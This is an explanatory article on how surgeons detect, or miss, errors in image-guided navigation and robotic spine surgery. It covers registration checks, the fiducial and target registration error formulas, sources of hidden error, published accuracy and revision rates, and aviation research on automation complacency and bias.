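# Automation complacency and error detection in surgical navigation and robotic guidance

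## How does surgical guidance work, and what is the surgeon left to check?

Image-guided navigation tracks a surgical instrument and shows its position on the patient's scans. Robotic guidance adds a robotic arm or powered tool that software positions, constrains or stops according to a surgical plan. Surgeons use both chiefly on the skull and the skeleton, because bone keeps its shape well enough for a scan to serve as a map. Navigation came into brain surgery in the 1990s and then spread to the spine. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first robot for placing spinal screws. Adoption has been slow. Siewerdsen (2025), in *Image-Guided Surgery*, describes three-dimensional navigation of the spine as only gradually getting past its early adopters, about 20% of the market.

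Both kinds of guidance are usually right, but people tend to check a reliable aid less, so they are more likely to miss its rare failures. How well a surgeon can protect a patient from such a failure depends on what the surgeon can check, which varies considerably from one step of the operation to the next.

### One screw, from the scan to the bone

A pedicle is a narrow bridge of bone between the front and back of a vertebra. Surgeons drive screws through pedicles to anchor the rods that hold an unstable spine together. The spinal cord and the aorta lie close by, as *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over* points out, so there is little room for error. Surgeons grade screw placement on the Gertzbein–Robbins scale. A grade A screw stays inside the pedicle, while a grade B screw breaks through the wall by less than 2 mm, grade C by 2 to 4 mm, grade D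 by 4 to 6 mm, and grade E by more than 6 mm.

*Robotic-Guided Spine Surgery* (Pojskić, Bopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the full process used in 109 operations at the University of Marburg. Before surgery the patient has a CT scan. Planning software identifies each vertebra in the scan and proposes a screw for it, and the surgeon corrects the proposals by hand. The surgeon can see whether the label for the fourth lumbar vertebra is on that vertebra, for example, and whether the planned path stays inside bone in every slice. This check only compares the software's output with the scan, so it can't show whether the spine has the same shape on the operating table as it had in the scanner. The Marburg surgeons also have one independent check of the labels, because they find the right vertebrae with live X-ray (fluoroscopy) before they cut the skin.

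The surgeon next clamps a reference array, a small frame that the tracking camera can see, to one of the bony ridges along the back. A CT scanner at the operating table takes a new scan in 7 to 12 seconds, during a pause in the patient's breathing. The system uses this scan to compute the registration, which aligns the patient's body with the images. The registration is a shift and a rotation that map every position in the room to a position in the scan. In a simple method that Siewerdsen describes, someone touches at least three points on the patient, not all in one line, that are also visible in the image, and software looks for the shift and rotation that bring the two sets of points closest together. When the scanner is in the room, nobody has to touch these points, because the camera can track the scanner itself. The Marburg software then aligns the older scan, which has the plan on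 it, with the new one, and the path of the drill depends on both alignments.

Registration is the step that a surgeon can least judge from the screen, because a shifted image of the spine can look normal. The direct test is to touch a piece of anatomy with a tracked pointer and see whether the screen shows the tip in the same place. *Power-drill fluoroscopy-controlled technique as an alternative to navigation-assisted pedicle screw placement* (Corr, Kareem and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version from St. Gallen, Switzerland, where surgeons touch several exposed landmarks before they prepare any pedicle. If the tip appears in the wrong place, they recheck the array and, if necessary, repeat the scan.

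Bone is smooth in places and it can be hard to touch the same landmark twice, so some teams add an artificial one. *Image-Guided Navigation in Spine Surgery* describes a workflow in which the surgeon puts small metal screws into the bony ridges at the top and bottom of the exposed spine before the scan. The team finds metal visually more reliable than natural bone. *Real-Time navigation calibration for pedicle screw placement in neurofibromatosis Type 1–associated scoliosis* describes a pin placed in the vertebra that will receive the screw. The surgeons accept the navigation if the pin on the screen lies within 2 mm and 5 degrees of the real one. Five degrees is a generous limit, since it shifts the far end of a 40 mm path by about 3.5 mm, but the surgeons also correct the path for deviations within that limit.

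The surgeon has to trust the alignment wherever the pointer cannot reach. The pointer touches the back surface of the vertebra, and the surgeon has to infer that the alignment also holds deep in the pedicle. In 37 of the 109 Marburg operations, the surgeons worked through the skin and left most of the bone covered, so they checked the pointer against markers stuck to the skin and the spot where the array meets the bone. Some systems also display their own accuracy figure. In *Accuracy of robot-assisted anterior transpedicular screws in the subaxial cervical spine*, a cadaver study, the robot displayed a mean error below 0.5 mm in every procedure. It computed that figure from the same five reference points it had used for the alignment, so a low error does not guarantee a good fit at the screw.

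The system then has to track the instruments. Most systems use an infrared camera that detects markers on the tools and on a reference frame attached to the patient. Others generate a magnetic field and calculate a tool's position from the current induced in small coils inside it. In both cases, Siewerdsen notes, navigation assumes that the reference frame stays rigidly fixed to the patient. Surgeons can check part of the tracking. In *Simultaneous Single‐Position Oblique Lumbar Interbody Fusion and Percutaneous Pedicle Screw Fixation*, they place the tip of each tool in a hollow in the frame and see whether the system shows it there. This confirms the tool's position relative to the frame, but the check would still pass if the frame had been knocked out of place on the patient. Only touching the anatomy again, or a marker fixed to it, can reveal that. For this reason, the team in the cadaver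 study periodically moved its robotic arm back to a marker on the breastbone.

The display then shows the tool, the scan and the planned path together. In *Robotic navigation can help reduce the cognitive workload of orthopaedic surgeons*, Morse, Dowdell and colleagues (2025) list as an advantage the visual cue that robotic platforms give when a screw leaves the planned path. The cue is useful against an unsteady hand, but it compares a computed position with a plan. If the registration under both is wrong, a screw can follow the line on the screen exactly and still enter the wrong part of the vertebra.

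In Marburg the robotic arm now lines itself up with the plan. The surgeon pushes a drill guide through the arm onto the bone, presses hard so that the drill does not skid, drills, and leaves a thin wire in the hole for the screw to follow. The surgeon can now check the hole by feel, independently of the robot, because bone resists a drill or a probe, while a hole through the wall of the pedicle lets the probe slip into soft tissue. In St. Gallen the surgeons feel the walls of every drilled hole with a probe before inserting the screw.

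Corr and colleagues' comparison of screws placed with and without navigation shows how good this direct evidence can be. Some surgeons at their hospital used no navigation for routine degenerative disease. They drilled by feel with a thin flexible bit and took X-rays from two directions before placing each screw. Among 35 matched patients in each group, 97.8% of the screws placed this way were grade A or B, against 93.5% of the navigated ones. The study is small, retrospective and limited to one hospital, and it excludes the distorted spines for which surgeons most want navigation. Several systematic reviews favour navigation over conventional techniques overall. Still, the study shows that touch and a well-timed X-ray give useful information about where a screw is going, and both are available to surgeons who use navigation.

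The strongest check is a new three-dimensional scan, which usually comes last. The Marburg surgeons scan after placing the screws. Of their 688 screws, 646 were grade A or B, 22 were C, 12 were D and 8 were E, and the surgeons revised seven during the same operation. A scan at that stage can save the patient a second operation, but it comes too late to prevent drilling in the wrong place.

### Three degrees of help

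The Marburg arm is at the upper end of what guidance now does, and the pointer is at the lower end. With a pointer, the surgeon works with ordinary instruments and, when in doubt, stops, holds the pointer to the spot and reads the position off the screen. Navigated control is between the two. The system tracks the powered instrument continuously and can also stop it. Before the operation, someone has to outline on the scan the region in which the surgeon may work. During the operation, the software keeps computing the distance between the drill and the border of that region, and stops the drill when it reaches the border. Surgeons have used navigated control in the bone behind the ear, where the facial nerve runs.

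Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a way to compare such systems. They divide the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each class can be automated to any degree, from not at all to fully, and one system can be highly automated in one class and only slightly in another.

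| | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting the action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | Position, when the surgeon asks | Position drawn on the scan | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Navigated control | Position, continuously | Distance to the planned border | Software sets the stop, surgeon the rest | Surgeon moves the drill, software can cut its power |
| Robotic arm | Position, continuously | Position compared with the plan | Surgeon approves a path, which software may have proposed | Arm holds the direction, surgeon drills |

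Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues (2009), in *Automation in Surgery*, rate ordinary navigation as a low to medium level of information automation because the surgeon still makes every decision and movement. Navigated control and the arm extend into the last two columns. Navigated control lets the surgeon choose the direction but enforces a boundary. The arm fixes the direction while the surgeon advances the drill, which in Marburg has a mechanical stop to limit depth. Siewerdsen accordingly calls most bone robots computer-controlled tool holders.

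Each time surgeons use a pointer, they compare the position the system shows with the spot they are looking at. With the other two, the aid works all the time and this comparison becomes an extra task. Morse and colleagues report a non-randomised trial in which surgeons rated the mental workload of planning and placing screws as lower with a robot than with CT-based navigation, but there was no significant difference for preparing and calibrating the system. The ratings don't show whether surgeons used the capacity they gained for checking.

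### Where learned models sit

So far, learned models (software trained on data) are used mostly for the labelling and planning steps. On 12 February 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared Medtronic's Stealth AXiS, which combines navigation with an optional robotic arm. One neural network marks out the vertebrae in the scan. A second compares candidate screw positions with positions that experts chose, and the system recommends the candidate most like theirs. The surgeon can change or override the plan before approving it, and neither network keeps learning after installation. The same document reports that, under representative worst-case conditions, the whole system has a mean error of at most 2 degrees in direction and 2 mm in position, which is the upper limit for a grade B breach.

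The FDA cleared a narrower product, Agada Medical's Spine Auto-Seg, on 29 June 2026 (FDA, 2026). It uses four neural networks to segment and label the vertebrae and pelvis. The regulatory text, copied in Innolitics' *Auto-Seg (SO-0012), Spine Auto-Seg (SO-0012)*, restricts its output to supporting information for the surgeon's own decision. Researchers are also training networks to compute the alignment between images, though Siewerdsen (2025) described such methods as largely at the research stage.

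Both products rely on a person to catch a wrong label or plan. Researchers who study human error have several terms for the ways this check can fail.

### Terms for checking and for failing to check

The standard definition of situation awareness, which Bahner-Heyne and colleagues apply to surgery, has three layers: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A surgeon drilling a pedicle has all three if she notices that the bone has become harder, understands that the drill has reached the outer wall, and expects to break through within a millimetre or two.

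Automation complacency means checking an automated aid less than its failures warrant, so that a failure is missed or noticed late. For example, a surgeon tests the registration at the start, an assistant then leans on the reference array, and the surgeon drills four more pedicles without touching a landmark to recheck the registration. Automation bias means following an aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when other evidence contradicts that output. For example, the probe slips into soft tissue, but the surgeon trusts the screen, which shows the tip well inside bone. A surgeon can make the same mistake when the aid gives no warning. Under navigated control, the surgeon may take a running drill as proof that the nerve is far off.

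Complacency and bias overlap, but they call for different remedies because the complacent surgeon never collected the contrary evidence, while the biased surgeon already had it. A bad outcome alone does not establish either one, since a surgeon may touch every landmark carefully and still miss an error that the check is too coarse to show.

A miss occurs when the surgeon accepts wrong guidance, for instance because the pointer seems to sit on the right spot when the alignment is 4 mm off. A false rejection occurs when the surgeon rejects correct guidance, for instance because their hand slips on the landmark and the team repeats a good scan. Sensitivity is the share of wrong guidance that a check catches, and specificity is the share of correct guidance that it lets through.

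In an invented example, 20 out of 1,000 registrations are wrong by enough to matter. Surgeons check all 1,000 with the pointer and catch 15 of the 20, a sensitivity of 75%. They also reject 49 of the 980 good registrations, a specificity of 95%. The team therefore stops 64 times, and more than three-quarters of those stops are false alarms, even though the check is fairly good.

In Marburg, draping the patient and repeating the scan takes 10 to 15 minutes and exposes the patient to another dose of radiation. A surgeon who tightens the limit, say from 2 mm to 1 mm, will miss fewer errors but repeat more scans. A claim that surgeons catch most guidance errors is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many good registrations they also rejected.

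## How can guidance be wrong while the screen looks right?

Navigation software computes the picture on the screen from the scan, the registration, the position of the reference frame and the stored shape of the tool. If one of those inputs is wrong, the picture looks just as sharp. Surgeons can notice the error only when something else conflicts with the picture, such as a landmark under the pointer, the feel of the bone or a new X-ray. They have to look for most of these cues deliberately.

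### Seven errors and their cues

The registration can be poor from the start. *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration* compares two ways of registering the head in eleven patients. The surgeon either touches markers stuck to the skin or traces the skin so that software can fit the traced shape to the scan (surface matching). At a target marker, the average error was 2.5 mm with the adhesive markers and 5.4 mm with surface matching. One of the navigation systems allowed a second attempt at surface matching, which increased the error in every case, by 1 mm on average. The screen alone doesn't reveal these errors, so the surgeon has to look for a mismatch between where the pointer touches a landmark on the patient and where the screen shows the pointer.

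Some systems use 2D/3D registration, which aligns X-ray images from the operating room with the earlier scan. A single X-ray flattens everything along the beam, so software has trouble recovering depth from one view (Unberath, Gao and colleagues, 2021, *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-guided Interventions*). The software can also settle on a wrong alignment if its starting guess is too far from the right one. The simplest check is to lay the projected scan over the X-ray and see whether they match. An alignment that is wrong only in depth can pass that check, and exposing the error takes an X-ray from another angle.

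A second error arises when someone knocks the reference frame after registration. In a small trial of navigation for ear surgery, Schneider, Anschuetz and colleagues (2021), in *Freehand Stereotactic Image-Guidance Tailored to Neurotologic Surgery*, screwed a tripod to the skull to carry both the reference points and the tracker. In one of three patients, it came loose while the surgeons worked on scarred tissue and eventually fell off. A frame that slips by a degree and then holds is much harder to notice than one that falls off, because the system keeps drawing the tool relative to the frame. To detect the slip, the surgeon has to touch a landmark some distance from the frame again.

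Bones and soft tissue can also move after the scan. The spine is a chain of separate bones, and the frame usually sits on only one of them. If the surgeon presses a drill against another vertebra, that vertebra can shift while its image on the screen stays where it was. A landmark on the vertebra with the frame will still match, so to detect the shift, the surgeon has to touch the vertebra that will receive the screw. Registering again corrects for a displaced frame, but it can't realign the image with anatomy that has changed shape. Siewerdsen notes that the team then needs a model of the deformation or a new image.

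Guidance can also be wrong because a tool is bent or wrongly calibrated. The camera tracks only the markers on the handle, and the software calculates the tip's position from the tool's stored length and shape. A bent probe therefore still appears straight. If the bend moves the tip by 3 mm, the tip on the screen is 3 mm off, however good the registration is. Pojskić and colleagues list a wrongly registered screwdriver among the causes of misplaced screws. If the surgeon puts the tip in the hollow of the reference frame, the error appears on the screen as a gap, but only during the test.

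A drill can skid down a sloping bone surface before it starts to cut, which surgeons call skiving. The hole can then start several millimetres to one side even though the registration, the plan and the arm's position are all correct. If the whole tracked tool tilts, the line on the screen moves off the plan. But if only the thin bit flexes beyond its guide, the markers don't move and the line stays on the plan. The surgeon then has to notice the error by seeing the bone, feeling the slip or probing the finished hole. Pojskić and colleagues discuss skiving and an earlier trial by Ringel, in which 85% of robotic screws ended up in an acceptable position, compared with 93% of freehand screws.

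Guidance can also be accurate to a millimetre on the wrong vertebra. Because neighbouring vertebrae look alike, someone may mislabel the scan, or software may match an X-ray of the third lumbar vertebra to the fourth in the scan and still find a good fit. The surgeon can detect the error by counting from a fixed point such as the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, but only if the image on the screen includes that point. A close-up of two neatly aligned vertebrae does not help. Even a careful count can go wrong if the patient has an extra lumbar vertebra and the planner and surgeon count from different ends.

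Finally, someone may load another patient's scan, or an old scan of the right patient. The name and date shown with the images normally make the error detectable from the start, if somebody reads them. Another patient's scan will often fit badly too. An old scan is harder to spot because the name is right and most of the bone still matches.

### Why a good fit does not guarantee accuracy at the target

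After registration, many systems display an error in millimetres. This is usually the fiducial registration error (FRE), the root-mean-square size of the small gaps that remain between reference points on the patient (fiducials) and the same points in the scan after the best possible match. A surgeon can easily mistake it for the accuracy of the guidance, which is described by the target registration error (TRE). TRE is the distance between where the system places a point of interest, such as the tip of a planned screw, and where that point really is.

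The patient's safety depends on TRE, but a system can display only FRE. *Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* explains that nobody can measure TRE directly except at reference points or landmarks whose position is already known. In ear surgery, even an exposed landmark may not be a precise enough reference. Schneider and colleagues had no reference accurate enough to confirm errors below 0.5 mm in patients, so they asked five surgeons to judge pairs of images instead.

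J. Michael Fitzpatrick, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, worked out with colleagues in the 1990s how the two errors relate. Both depend on the fiducial localization error (FLE), which is the error in locating a single reference point. FLE arises when a hand slips on a marker, for instance, or when the scan is too coarse to show the marker's exact centre. Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, gives these approximations for N reference points:

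mean FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × mean FLE²

mean TRE² = (mean FLE²/N) × [1 + ⅓ × (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

The means are averages over many registrations with the same layout of points. The numbers 1 to 3 refer to the layout's principal axes, three perpendicular lines through the centre of the points that follow the directions of their spread. For each axis, d is the target's distance from that axis, and f is the root-mean-square distance of the reference points from it. The approximations assume that FLE is normally distributed, equally large at every point and in every direction, and independent between points.

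Suppose the surgeon uses four points at the corners of a regular tetrahedron with 80 mm edges, so f is 40 mm for every axis, and FLE is 1 mm. The first formula gives a mean FRE² of 0.5 mm², so FRE is about 0.7 mm. For a target at the centre of the points, every d is zero and TRE is 0.5 mm. If the target instead lies on one principal axis, 100 mm from the centre, d is zero for that axis and 100 mm for the other two. The mean TRE² is ¼ × [1 + ⅓ × (0 + 6.25 + 6.25)], or about 1.29 mm², and TRE is about 1.1 mm.

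| Target's distance from the centre of the points | FRE | TRE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.7 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 50 mm | 0.7 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 100 mm | 0.7 mm | 1.1 mm |
| 150 mm | 0.7 mm | 1.6 mm |

The FRE column never changes because the first formula includes neither d nor f. If the same four points sat closer together, with f at 20 mm, TRE at 100 mm would rise to about 2.1 mm, but the display would still show about 0.7 mm. Using six points instead of four, with the same spread, would raise FRE from 0.7 to 0.8 mm while lowering TRE at 100 mm from 1.1 to 0.9 mm, so a surgeon who judged by the display would prefer the less accurate registration.

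Some systems flag the reference point with the largest gap, which encourages the surgeon to drop it. Fitzpatrick simulated 1,000 registrations and found that dropping the worst point lowered the average FRE and raised the average TRE. He says every simulation so far supports this result, though there is no proof.

*Intraoral Scanning Enables Virtual-Splint-Based Non-Invasive Registration Protocol for Maxillofacial Surgical Navigation* compares four registration methods on a skull model and shows the effect of distance in practice. One method's reference points were centred just below the tip of the nasal bone, and its guidance was more accurate in the middle of the face than in the lower jaw. The other three methods' points were centred on the level where the teeth meet, and their guidance was more accurate in the lower jaw. In patients, *Electromagnetic surgical navigation in patients undergoing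 mandibular surgery* reports a mean FRE of 1.2 mm and target errors of 2.6 and 3.2 mm. The formulas don't explain that whole gap, because poor fixation of the sensor to the jaw and the difficulty of touching the check landmarks exactly also contributed.

*Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (Fitzpatrick, 2009) shows that an unusually low FRE does not mean an unusually good registration for an individual patient. The reason is how the fitting handles errors. Four points in space have twelve coordinates, each with some error. The fitting adjusts six numbers, three for the shift and three for the rotation, to bring the paired points as close together as possible. On average, this absorbs six twelfths of the squared error. The other half remains as the gaps between the pairs, which is where the factor 1 − 2/N comes from.

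The absorbed half of the error displaces the target because it has gone into the shift and rotation. FRE measures only the half that remains, and under the assumptions above the two halves vary independently. Fitzpatrick also simulated 100,000 registrations with four points on top of the head, a target near the base of the skull and an FLE of 1 mm. The correlation between FRE and TRE was 0.004.

In an extreme case, four markers might sit on loose skin that has slid 3 mm towards the ear since the scan. All four points are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so the fitting still aligns them perfectly. The display shows an FRE close to zero, but the guidance is 3 mm off everywhere in the head.

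In 2009, Fitzpatrick advised surgeons to stop using fiducial registration error (FRE) to judge registration quality for an individual patient. In a later lecture, he kept one use for it, as a warning that a marker may have moved or the system may be broken when FRE is far above its usual level. An FRE below the usual level adds no information. This exception is compatible with his earlier advice, because the proof that FRE and target registration error (TRE) are uncorrelated holds for a given level of ordinary random error, and a displaced marker is not ordinary random error. He also suggests why many people believe the two are correlated. When he plotted simulations with small and large fiducial localization error together, FRE and TRE rose together across the whole set, although they were unrelated within each level of localization error. A hospital that pools careful and careless registrations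 could see the same pattern.

### A frame that turns by one degree

The formulas describe the error at registration, and knocking the frame afterwards adds to it. Suppose an assistant's elbow turns the frame by 1° about its clamp. The system treats the frame as fixed relative to the patient, so it now draws every tool as though the patient had turned by 1° instead. For a point at right angles to the axis, the displacement is the angle in radians multiplied by the distance from the pivot. One degree is 0.01745 radians, so a point 150 mm away shifts by 2.6 mm. A screw that would just have fitted inside the pedicle can now break through the wall by more than 2 mm, which makes it grade C.

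The displayed fit does not change, because the software calculated it from points located before the knock. A pointer check near the frame doesn't help much either, because the displacement 30 mm from the clamp is only 0.5 mm, too little for most people to notice on bone. When the Marburg surgeons worked through the skin, they checked the spot where the array meets the bone. That spot is the most likely to look right after a rotation, since it lies almost on the pivot. Checking it would reveal a frame that had slid along the bone, but a surgeon needs a landmark far from the clamp to detect a rotated frame.

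### How errors accumulate in a robotic system

A robot chains several measurements together, so an early error can pass through all the later steps. *System-Level Error Propagation and Tail-Risk Amplification in Reference-Based Robotic Navigation* (Hu, Li and Cao, 2026) analyses a robot that finds its target from two X-rays, one from the front and one from the side. The robot carries a reference structure with markers at known positions, which appear in both images. Software uses the markers to work out how each X-ray projects three-dimensional space onto a flat image. It then locates the target where the lines from the two images cross, and converts that position into a position for the tool. The paper examines what happens when the reference structure is mounted slightly crooked, which makes all the "known" positions wrong.

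The researchers modelled each X-ray as a pinhole camera and added normally distributed noise to the marker positions in the images. They assumed that this noise is independent of the mounting error and, in the main simulation, that the last conversion, from target to tool, is perfect. They ran 2,000 simulated trials for each setting. As they turned the reference structure from 0° to 2°, the mean error rose from 0.018 to 0.075 mm, and the 95th percentile, which only one trial in twenty exceeds, rose from 0.045 to 0.086 mm. Shifting the structure by up to 5 mm made almost no difference. This is odd, because in the paper's own equations displacing the structure directly displaces the computed target.

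The text gives the mean errors as 18 and 75 mm, a thousand times the values in the table. The table's values are more believable, because a 2° turn moves a point by 75 mm only if the point is more than two metres away.

Hu and colleagues' tables give little support for their conclusion that mounting error and image noise amplify each other and so produce rare, large deviations. The 95th percentile of deviation was 0.090 mm with moderate noise alone and 0.072 mm with the larger mounting error (2° and 5 mm) alone. With both it was 0.108 mm, well below their sum. Under heavy noise, the larger mounting error lowered the 95th percentile from 0.240 to 0.219 mm.

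The researchers also tested a real X-ray machine on a rigid model, taking the structure apart and remounting it between measurements. Taking the error with a correctly mounted structure as zero, they found a mean error of 0.55 mm with a misalignment of about 1° and 2 mm, and 1.38 mm with about 2° and 5 mm. The larger error is roughly 19 times what the simulation produced for the same misalignment, so the simulation predicts the size of real errors poorly. In both conditions, the 95th percentile was about 1% above the mean.

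The bench test found a steady offset rather than occasional large misses. A steady offset may be harder for a surgeon to catch. Repeating a measurement reveals random scatter, but a crooked reference structure produces nearly the same error each time, and people tend to take agreement between measurements as a sign of accuracy.

### How often guidance goes wrong

Published studies count misplaced screws and cases in which surgeons abandoned the robot, which measure wrong guidance only indirectly. A screw can be misplaced even when the guidance is correct, because the surgeon chose a poor path or the drill skidded. Guidance can also be 2 mm off without consequence if the pedicle is wide.

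Accuracy rates overlap a good deal between techniques. *The Child's Age and the Size of the Curvature* summarises earlier series of freehand screws in spinal deformity, in which 89.5% to 96.3% were acceptable. Corr and colleagues found a rate within that range for navigation, 93.5%, but five of their 154 navigated screws were more than 4 mm outside the pedicle. None of the 224 screws that surgeons placed by feel and X-ray were that far out. The robotic screws in Marburg reached 94%, while *Comparative analysis of the pedicle screw accuracy, screw revision and loosening rate* (2025) cites robotic series with accuracy between 95% and 99%.

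Differences between hospitals can be as large as differences between techniques. *Hybrid-3D robotic suite in spine and trauma surgery* compares earlier studies that used the same robotic arm and navigation with different scanners. The share of acceptable screws was 86% in one study, 94% in another and 100% in a third, but the third had only 97 screws and the studies used different grading scales. Image quality, registration method and the alignment between scans may each explain part of the spread, so a hospital can't assume its own error rate will match the manufacturer's best published result.

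Reviews that pool many studies tend to favour guidance. *Robot-assisted technique versus freehand technique for spine surgery* (2025) reviews earlier meta-analyses. Twelve of fifteen meta-analyses found more screws entirely inside the pedicle with a robot than freehand. Only seven of twelve found an advantage when they counted every clinically acceptable screw, and the certainty of the evidence was mostly low. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes with moderate confidence that robots generally improve or preserve accuracy, with large differences between platforms. It also notes that a better-looking scan does not necessarily mean fewer nerve injuries or repeat operations.

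Repeat operations reflect patient outcomes more directly than screw placement does. *A Retrospective Cohort Study Comparing Robot-Assisted and Conventional Fluoroscopy-Guided Pedicle Screw Placement* reports perfect placement in 93% of robot patients and 79% of conventional ones. Surgeons had to revise misplaced screws in two robot patients (1.9%) and four conventional patients (3.5%), too few to show a difference. In *The Impact of Image-Guided Screw Placement on Unexpected Return* (2026), a meta-analysis of 91,285 patients, navigation roughly halved the odds of a hardware-related revision compared with freehand placement (odds ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.77). The odds ratio for robots was 0.83 (0.35 to 2.00), which is consistent with either a large benefit or a doubling of the odds. There is therefore a reasonably good case that navigation improves outcomes on average,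 even if the guidance is sometimes wrong.

Surgeons sometimes abandon the robot mid-operation and finish another way. In *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1* (2026), a British series, this happened in 2 of 39 operations (5.1%, confidence interval 1.4% to 16.9%). *Accuracy of Robot-Assisted Pedicle Screw Placement* (2026), from two centres, records no such case. The Marburg team switched from the arm to a navigated drill guide in nine cases, five for ergonomic reasons and two for technical ones, and left those screws out of its final accuracy figures.

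Abandonment figures include only problems that somebody noticed. Li and colleagues list failed registration among the causes of abandonment, but a visible failure is safer than a hidden one because the surgeon stops. The British team recorded no inaccurate registrations in 48 operations. Even if every error had been noticeable, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%. The team also judged screw positions from routine images without formal grading, so it could have missed small errors that gave no warning.

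### Why adverse-event reports cannot give a rate

The FDA keeps a public database of reports about device problems, called MAUDE. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analyses 521 of these reports about robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Surgeons switched to a manual technique in 71 of them (13.6%), and 77 (14.8%) described an injury to the patient. These percentages don't measure how often robotic hip operations go wrong, because the database doesn't contain the total number of operations.

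The number of failures is also uncertain, because a failure is reported only if someone notices a problem, connects it with the device and passes it on. More than half of the events in the hip reports were hardware failures during surgery, most often a broken handle or platform used to drive in the implant. Everyone at the table can see a broken handle, but a 3 mm registration error may leave the implant only slightly misplaced. If the surgeon then blames the anatomy, nobody files a report about the guidance.

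A recall for wrong positioning can establish that a product had a particular fault and which versions had it, but the number of devices recalled does not show in how many operations the fault misled someone. Reports and recalls are therefore better for discovering kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are, though the kinds they reveal tend to be those that people can see.

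## Why do people miss the failures of aids that usually work?

When an error leaves the screen looking normal, people find it only if they check for it. Psychologists first studied how well people check for such errors in aviation. In the 1970s, NASA's incident reporting system already had a code for pilot complacency, which its manual defined as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance". The evidence then came mostly from accidents and incidents in which investigators knew that a pilot had missed something but had to guess why.

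### A simulated cockpit with an imperfect monitor

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided what they describe as the first experimental evidence of such complacency. Forty people took part in two experiments, using a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. An earlier technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the main experiment, with 24 adults, in detail.

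The participants did three tasks at once. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice that the pointer had moved off centre and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults at unpredictable moments.

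The researchers varied how many of the 16 faults the computer caught. In the constant condition, it caught the same number in every block, 14 (87.5%) for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

Participants in the variable condition caught 82% of the faults that the computer missed, compared with 33% in the constant condition. The gap was not significant in the first ten minutes but was in every later block. When the computer stopped catching faults in the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

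The researchers had expected steady reliability to matter because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. When the computer's reliability stayed constant, it made no significant difference whether it caught 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults. But 24 people in four subgroups are too few to rule out an effect of the level of reliability. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite a later experiment in which people caught more failures when the aid was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

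Some details of the simulation resemble surgery. The green light stayed on during a failure, much as a navigation display still shows a sharp image when the registration is wrong. An undetected fault disappeared after ten seconds, and participants got feedback only for correct responses, so they had little chance to learn what they had missed. Surgeons who drill on a shifted registration may likewise not learn of it until the next scan, if there is one. However, the computer in the simulation was much less reliable than surgical navigation. The researchers suspected that complacency would also do harm with an aid that worked 99% of the time or more, but they didn't test one.

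In the other experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them when other work competed for their attention. Incident reports from real flights fit this result. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 such reports. Failure to monitor was the most common lapse in situation awareness, and distraction by another task was the most common reason for it.

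People also get worse at noticing failures over time, even without competing work. When a 30-minute session contained a single failure, more people noticed it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, and the same decline appeared in a simple watching task with nothing else to do. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary without new data, argues that nobody can sustain unbroken attention. If so, freeing a surgeon from every other duty would help for only part of an operation.

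### How attention moves away from the aid

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combined such findings into a single account. In this account, people with more to do than they can attend to must take attention from one task to give it to another. Each time they check a reliable aid, they find it was right and trust it more. When their workload rises, they take attention from the task that seems to need it least, which is usually the automated one.

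When a person skips a check, usually nothing bad happens because the aid is still right. The person has saved effort and seen no harm, so skipping the next check is easier. A failure can reverse this by lowering trust, but only if the person notices it. This would explain why, in the 1993 experiment, an aid that got visibly worse in every other ten-minute period kept people alert, while a steady one did not.

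Studies that track eye movements support the idea that attention shifts. Merritt and colleagues report that people who missed failures had looked less often at the automated task on the screen. Yet when two groups of researchers moved that task to the centre of the screen, people still missed failures. Evidently, people can miss information right in front of them if they are thinking about something else.

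Complacency and automation bias can overlap. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem the aid didn't flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. Someone who follows wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, which is also complacency, or may have looked without taking it in. For example, a surgeon can glance at an X-ray that shows the drill one vertebra too high and miss the problem because the screen has already labelled the vertebra. The record shows the same outcome in both cases, so an investigator usually can't tell them apart without knowing where the surgeon looked.

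According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affects novices, experts and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Gawron describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

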